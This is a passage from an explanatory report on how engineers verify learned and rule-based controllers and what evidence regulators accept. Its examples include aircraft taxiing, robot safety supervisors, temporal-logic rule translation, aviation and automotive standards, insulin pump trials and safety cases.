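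Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, apply this idea to a taxiing aircraft. An imaginary opponent chooses the perception error at every moment, within fixed limits. Their method works backwards in time to calculate the smallest distance to the runway's edge that the opponent can force from each state. The aircraft is safe if it starts from a state where that distance is positive.

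The limits came from errors measured on simulated images. The researchers proved that an aircraft starting on the centre line stays safe for 20 seconds when the limits are wide enough to include 99.68% of the measured errors. When the limits included 99.7%, the opponent could push the aircraft off the runway. Different steering constants kept it safe within these wider limits, so engineers can sometimes compensate for perception errors by changing the steering rule.

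At one picture per second, the remaining 0.32% would amount to an error outside the limits about once every five minutes. A long series of these errors might cause an accident, but a single one rarely would, because the proof already allows for the worst permitted error at every moment.

Random testing is a poor substitute for the imaginary opponent. Lin and colleagues also studied a rover that navigates by camera in the dark. They ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from each starting state and missed many of the unsafe states their method found. Random errors tend to cancel out, while the opponent can choose errors that all push in the same direction.

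A real attacker can also cause errors that never occurred in the measurements. *GUARDIAN* (2026) describes an aircraft taxiing system that is guaranteed to be safe from most starting positions under normal conditions, but small, carefully chosen changes to the camera images could still take the aircraft outside its safety limits.

### Robots that take instructions

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs a robot's movements. Other robots use a language model to write a plan and conventional software to carry out each step. These models typically have billions of weights, compared with about 5,000 in the networks that steer a robot around an obstacle in the closed-loop competition.

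Faster verifiers alone would not close this gap. Two numbers describe where the taxiing aircraft is, but the state of a kitchen includes every object in it and everyone who might walk in. If each of 20 objects can be in any of 10 places, a table of mistakes needs 10²⁰ rows. The checkers would also need a set of all the instructions people might give and a definition of the right response to each.

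Engineers can still prove limits that don't depend on how the model interprets an image or instruction. Suppose a robot's gripper moves at up to 0.5 metres per second, and a supervisor takes at most 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The gripper travels at most 0.05 metres before braking and 0.0625 metres while braking, or about 11 centimetres in total. If the supervisor stops the gripper whenever it comes within 12 centimetres of the edge of its permitted region, the gripper never leaves that region. Sensors in the joints measure the gripper's position, so this holds for every image and every instruction, including malicious ones. The engineers only have to show that the brakes can achieve this deceleration with the heaviest permitted load.

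Limits on speed and motor force work similarly, as do the control barrier functions that *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) uses to keep an F-16 within an invariant set. But a slow, gentle robot inside its permitted region can still hand a knife to a toddler. Even a rule to stay a metre away from people requires the robot to recognise people, so perception errors can make it fail.

### Turning sentences into rules

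To check a plan against a safety rule, a program needs the rule in a formal language. Linear temporal logic resembles Signal Temporal Logic but builds its rules from true-or-false statements instead of measured values. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must never enter the conference room while it is occupied. The correct formula is

always (occupied → robot not in the room)

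The survey prints this rule without the brackets. By the usual convention, "always" then applies only to "occupied", and the formula becomes

(always occupied) → robot not in the room

This rule forbids almost nothing, because it lets the robot interrupt every meeting of the day if the room is empty even once, for instance at midnight. The mistake is easy to overlook even though the sentence next to the formula is clear.

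A language model can translate sentences into such formulas, but it can make the same kind of mistake. If it translates 95% of rules correctly and its mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 rules in a set are right is only 36%. A program can help by generating example runs that a formula allows. If a run shows the robot walking into a meeting, a person will know that the rule is wrong without reading any logic.

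RoboGuard, which Zachary Ravichandran and colleagues presented in 2025, uses a language model to turn general safety rules into formulas about the robot's current surroundings. A conventional program then changes any plan that would violate those formulas. This second step can be rigorous, but it guarantees only that the plan obeys the formulas. The plan can still be unsafe if the language model left out a danger, or if the system misinterpreted the camera images and classified an occupied room as empty.

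Nobody knows how to translate some rules, such as "do not hand the child something dangerous", into a correct formula. Scissors may be fine for a ten-year-old but not for a two-year-old, a grape can choke a baby, and a mug is dangerous if it is full of hot tea. Engineers can substitute a rule that a program can check, such as "never release an object on this list within a metre of a person shorter than 1.4 metres". They could then prove that every plan obeys the substitute, provided the robot identifies objects and measures heights correctly. But the robot could still hand a child a mug of hot tea if nobody had put mugs on the list.

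## What evidence do regulators and standards accept?

Engineers can rarely prove everything that matters about a controller, so a regulator has to decide whether the evidence is good enough before a product such as an airliner or an insulin pump goes into service. Regulators usually ask how engineers built the system, how it performed in tests or trials, and what limits it while it runs. They seldom ask for a mathematical proof. They ask for more evidence when a failure could do more harm.

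### Why rules fit the old method better

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept the DO-178C standard for aircraft software. It sorts software into levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. For critical software, engineers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it.

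Hand-written rules suit this method well. TCAS II, for example, must not advise faster descents below 1,450 feet. An engineer can point to that condition in the code, test it at 1,440 and 1,460 feet, and catch a typing error like the one in the early version. If a network had learned the same behaviour, the engineer could not trace any of its weights back to the requirement.

Under DO-178C, engineers must also measure how much of the code their tests run. If they tested a rule-based cruise controller only on an empty road, its braking rules would never run, and a coverage tool would report the gap. A neural network does the same multiplications and additions for every input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage, so the measure no longer reveals untested behaviour.

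Under EASA's approach, a fuzzy controller with a fixed rule table should count as conventional software. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's blog summary of an EASA paper, reports that the agency separates hand-written, traceable rules from "symbolic AI", which draws its own inferences from stored knowledge and needs new kinds of oversight. But tracing only shows that software meets its requirements, and the requirements themselves can be unsafe, as they were for MCAS, which worked as Boeing had specified.

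### Aircraft: frozen networks in less critical roles

EASA replaces tracing with "learning assurance", which examines the data and the training. Applicants must define the operating domain, show that the data represent it, and test the network on separate data. They must also document every step from the raw data to the finished network and quantify how well its performance carries over to new inputs.

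These objectives come from concept papers, which are not binding. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA (2026) still calls it a proposal in a paper prepared for a conference in September 2026. A second proposal has to connect the specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation, and Unmanned Airspace reported that it would follow in 2026.

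Networks are not allowed to keep learning in service. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that learning should happen offline, with each update going through a controlled and documented change. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA will at first exclude levels A and B and accept only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labeled with the correct answers.

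That excludes controllers trained by reinforcement learning, like the one that steers the competition's robot around its obstacle. The ACAS Xu networks did learn from a table of correct answers, but collision avoidance is probably too critical, since TCAS II software has to meet level B. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present. Comments closed on 12 August, and the draft doesn't approve anything by itself.

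Industry has been writing a shared standard, ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, through a joint committee set up in 2019. According to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only supervised networks that don't change after deployment, up to level C. It excludes information security and human factors, and leaves reinforcement learning to a second issue. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

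According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the standard emphasizes the development process too much over the finished network, because a careful process can still produce a bad network. The FAA wants measurements of the network itself, such as its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small input changes, and how completely the data cover the domain. The process still matters, because an expected error is weak evidence if nobody checked where the test data came from.

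The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is frozen, from "learning" AI, and the FAA will at first approve only the learned kind. The roadmap contains principles instead of detailed rules, and the FAA settles the required evidence project by project. In the first notable case, Collins Aerospace replaced a heavy calculation with a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is only level D. Collins documented the network's operating domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed that such evidence could satisfy its rules.

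Ryan (2026) reports in *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* that New Zealand's regulator has reviewed the software testing of two parts of a system meant to fly an aircraft from take-off to touchdown. One part uses machine learning to interpret spoken instructions from air traffic control. Merlin says it has agreed with the regulator on the evidence for that function, but the system is not yet certified.

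The 2021 version of ASTM F3269, an industry standard for runtime assurance, describes how a supervisor made up of a monitor, a switch and a backup can bound a complex function. The strictest evidence then concerns these simpler parts, and the complex function could in principle change after approval. But a regulator has to accept this argument for each aircraft, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not relax its requirements for a learned component merely because it is part of a larger system. An applicant would probably have to show that the supervisor prevents every dangerous outcome the learned component could cause.

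### Roads and factories

| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 | Dangers that arise in a road vehicle although nothing has broken |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | Safety of AI components in road vehicles |
| UL 4600 | First edition 2020, third edition 2023 | The safety case for a vehicle that drives itself |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force since January 2021 | Approval of automated lane keeping |
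| IEC 61511 | Second edition 2016 | Safety systems in the process industry |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Machines sold in the EU, including self-evolving safety components |

ISO 21448 addresses dangers that arise without any part failing, such as Waymo's school bus violations. It classifies scenarios by whether they are safe and whether they are known. Developers have to make the known dangerous scenarios acceptably rare or harmless, and search for unknown ones. Because the search could go on indefinitely, they also have to argue that they have looked long enough.

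UN Regulation 157 states some requirements as formulas. If another car cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, in seconds, is greater than

v/(2·6) + 0.35

where v is the speed difference in metres per second. The formula corresponds to braking at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.35 seconds. At a difference of 10 metres per second, the car must cope if it has more than 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The requirement applies to every such cut-in and to any kind of controller, but the authorities check it with an audit and a limited number of tests.

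UN working groups have also drafted a regulation for automated driving in general, based on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer, tests, and reports from the road. They scheduled the vote for June 2026, so the regulation could take effect in early 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly acts afterwards, through recalls.

In the process industry, Fink and colleagues note that IEC 61511 does not consider neural networks for safety instrumented systems, the separate systems that shut a plant down in an emergency. Engineers therefore have no recognised way to justify using a network there, although the standard doesn't ban it. The more general standard, IEC 61508, lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at the top three of its four safety levels. A network can still run the plant day to day, with a conventional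 shutdown system to limit it.

Fink and colleagues say that the newer standards ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/IEC 24029 and ISO/IEC 5469 recommend formal verification for high-risk systems. Their paper describes a process in which a safety engineer states a requirement, a control engineer turns it into a measurable limit, and a specialist in formal methods turns that limit into something a verifier can check. These specialists often have to repeat the process because they mean different things by the same words.

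Unlike the aviation rules, the EU Machinery Regulation provides for some machines to change after sale. If a safety component has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, an outside body must assess it before the manufacturer can sell it. The machine must never act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must always be able to correct it. A supervisor like the one that kept a robot's gripper inside its region could help keep the machine within those limits. The regulation doesn't make clear whether a network frozen before sale counts as self-evolving.

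### Insulin pumps: trials and dose limits

A person with type 1 diabetes can die from too much insulin or too little, and no equations predict exactly how a given patient will respond. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has nevertheless approved several systems that read a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjust an insulin pump. It approved the first, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in September 2016. In the main trial, 124 people used the system for about three months, with no comparison group. During 12,389 patient-days, nobody had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin.

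That is about 34 patient-years. By the formula for clean tests, the trial shows with 95% confidence that severe lows happen less often than about once every 11 patient-years. That limit would still allow up to roughly 9,000 severe lows a year among 100,000 users.

Medtronic's later 780G, which the FDA approved in April 2023, includes fuzzy-logic methods from the Israeli company DreaMed. In its US trial of 157 adolescents and adults, again without a comparison group, participants' time in the target glucose range of 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre rose from 68.8% to 74.5%. In the FLAIR trial, 113 young people used an early version of the 780G and the older 670G for 12 weeks each, in random order. Their glucose was too high for 34% of the daytime with the newer algorithm and 37% with the older one.

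The FDA set special controls for interoperable dosing software, which can work with different pumps and sensors, when it authorised Tandem's Control-IQ in December 2019. Manufacturers must provide clinical data from the intended patients, show that people can use the system correctly, secure its connections, and keep treatment safe if a connection fails. The controls do not require a proof that the algorithm keeps glucose in range. Control-IQ's evidence included a six-month randomised trial of 168 people. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with the system and stayed at 59% in the comparison group.

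Control-IQ also limits its own doses. When it forecasts glucose above 180, it can give at most one correction an hour, set at 60% of the calculated dose and capped at 6 units. Suppose the forecast is 230, the target is 110, and one unit normally lowers this patient's glucose by 40. The full correction would be 120/40 = 3 units, so the system gives 1.8, which should bring glucose to 158. If the patient has just exercised and is twice as sensitive as usual, 1.8 units lower it by 144, to 86, which is still safe. The full 3 units would have lowered it by up to 240, enough to kill. The reduced dose is safe only if the patient's sensitivity doesn't rise even further, and no theorem guarantees that it won't.

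Developers do use mechanistic models before the trials. In 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua, with 300 virtual patients, as a substitute for animal tests. Developers test an algorithm on the simulator's equations, but they don't have to prove anything about the algorithm.

Unlike the aviation regulators, the FDA has cleared a controller that keeps adapting in use. This controller, the iLet, starts from the patient's weight and adjusts its insulin dosing over time, following fixed rules. In a 13-week randomised trial with 326 people, average glucose improved. Severe low-glucose events occurred at a rate of 17.7 per 100 patient-years with the iLet and 10.8 with ordinary care. These rates are based on only about ten events with the iLet and three with ordinary care, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial can't rule out a real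 increase.

The recalls of such systems have often concerned the equipment around the algorithm:

- In 2020, Medtronic recalled 322,005 pumps, including 670Gs, because a ring that holds the insulin cartridge could break or go missing. It had received reports of 2,175 injuries and one death.
- In 2023, Insulet corrected an Omnipod 5 phone app that could drop a leading decimal point, so that a dose entered as .5 units became 5.
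- In 2024, Tandem corrected a phone app that kept restarting and drained the pump's battery. It had received 224 reports of injuries.

A proof about the dosing algorithm would not have prevented any of these faults. A limit on single doses could have blocked some of the tenfold errors if the patient had set it low enough.

### Putting the evidence together

UL 4600 requires the manufacturer to combine its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Each piece of evidence covers an assumption that another leaves open. For example, the claim that a car will not run into the car ahead on a motorway could rest on a proof that the supervisor keeps a safe gap if the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared or harder. Brake tests support that figure on dry roads. Recorded drives show how large the distance sensor's errors can be, and the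 supervisor adds a margin for them. Since the car cannot brake that hard on wet roads, a monitor has to detect rain and make the supervisor use a longer gap.

The argument can still be weak in the parts that get little attention. A long formal proof may impress a reader much more than the rain sensor does, although the claim depends just as much on the sensor. If assessors are 95% sure of each of the argument's four parts, their confidence that all four hold could be as low as 80%, because the 5% doubts can add up. Making the proof perfect would raise that minimum only to 85%.

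Nancy Leveson, who had checked TCAS II for conflicting rules, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. Her argument is supported by the loss of an RAF Nimrod, which had a safety case but caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the beginning that the aircraft was safe anyway.

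Defenders reply that the Nimrod safety case was badly made, and that leaving out the argument would not remove its assumptions. Without a safety case, the car would still depend on its rain sensor, but perhaps nobody would have written that down. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose that authors also record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and keep each one visible until someone answers it. For the car, one defeater might be that the monitor detects falling rain but not a road still wet an hour later.

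This helps only if somebody has the skill and incentive to look for defeaters, which is why UL 4600 requires an independent assessment. It also requires the manufacturer to keep measuring whether the argument's assumptions hold once the vehicle is in service. If cars often braked at less than 6 metres per second squared on roads the monitor had classed as dry, the manufacturer would have to revise the safety case, even if no car had crashed.
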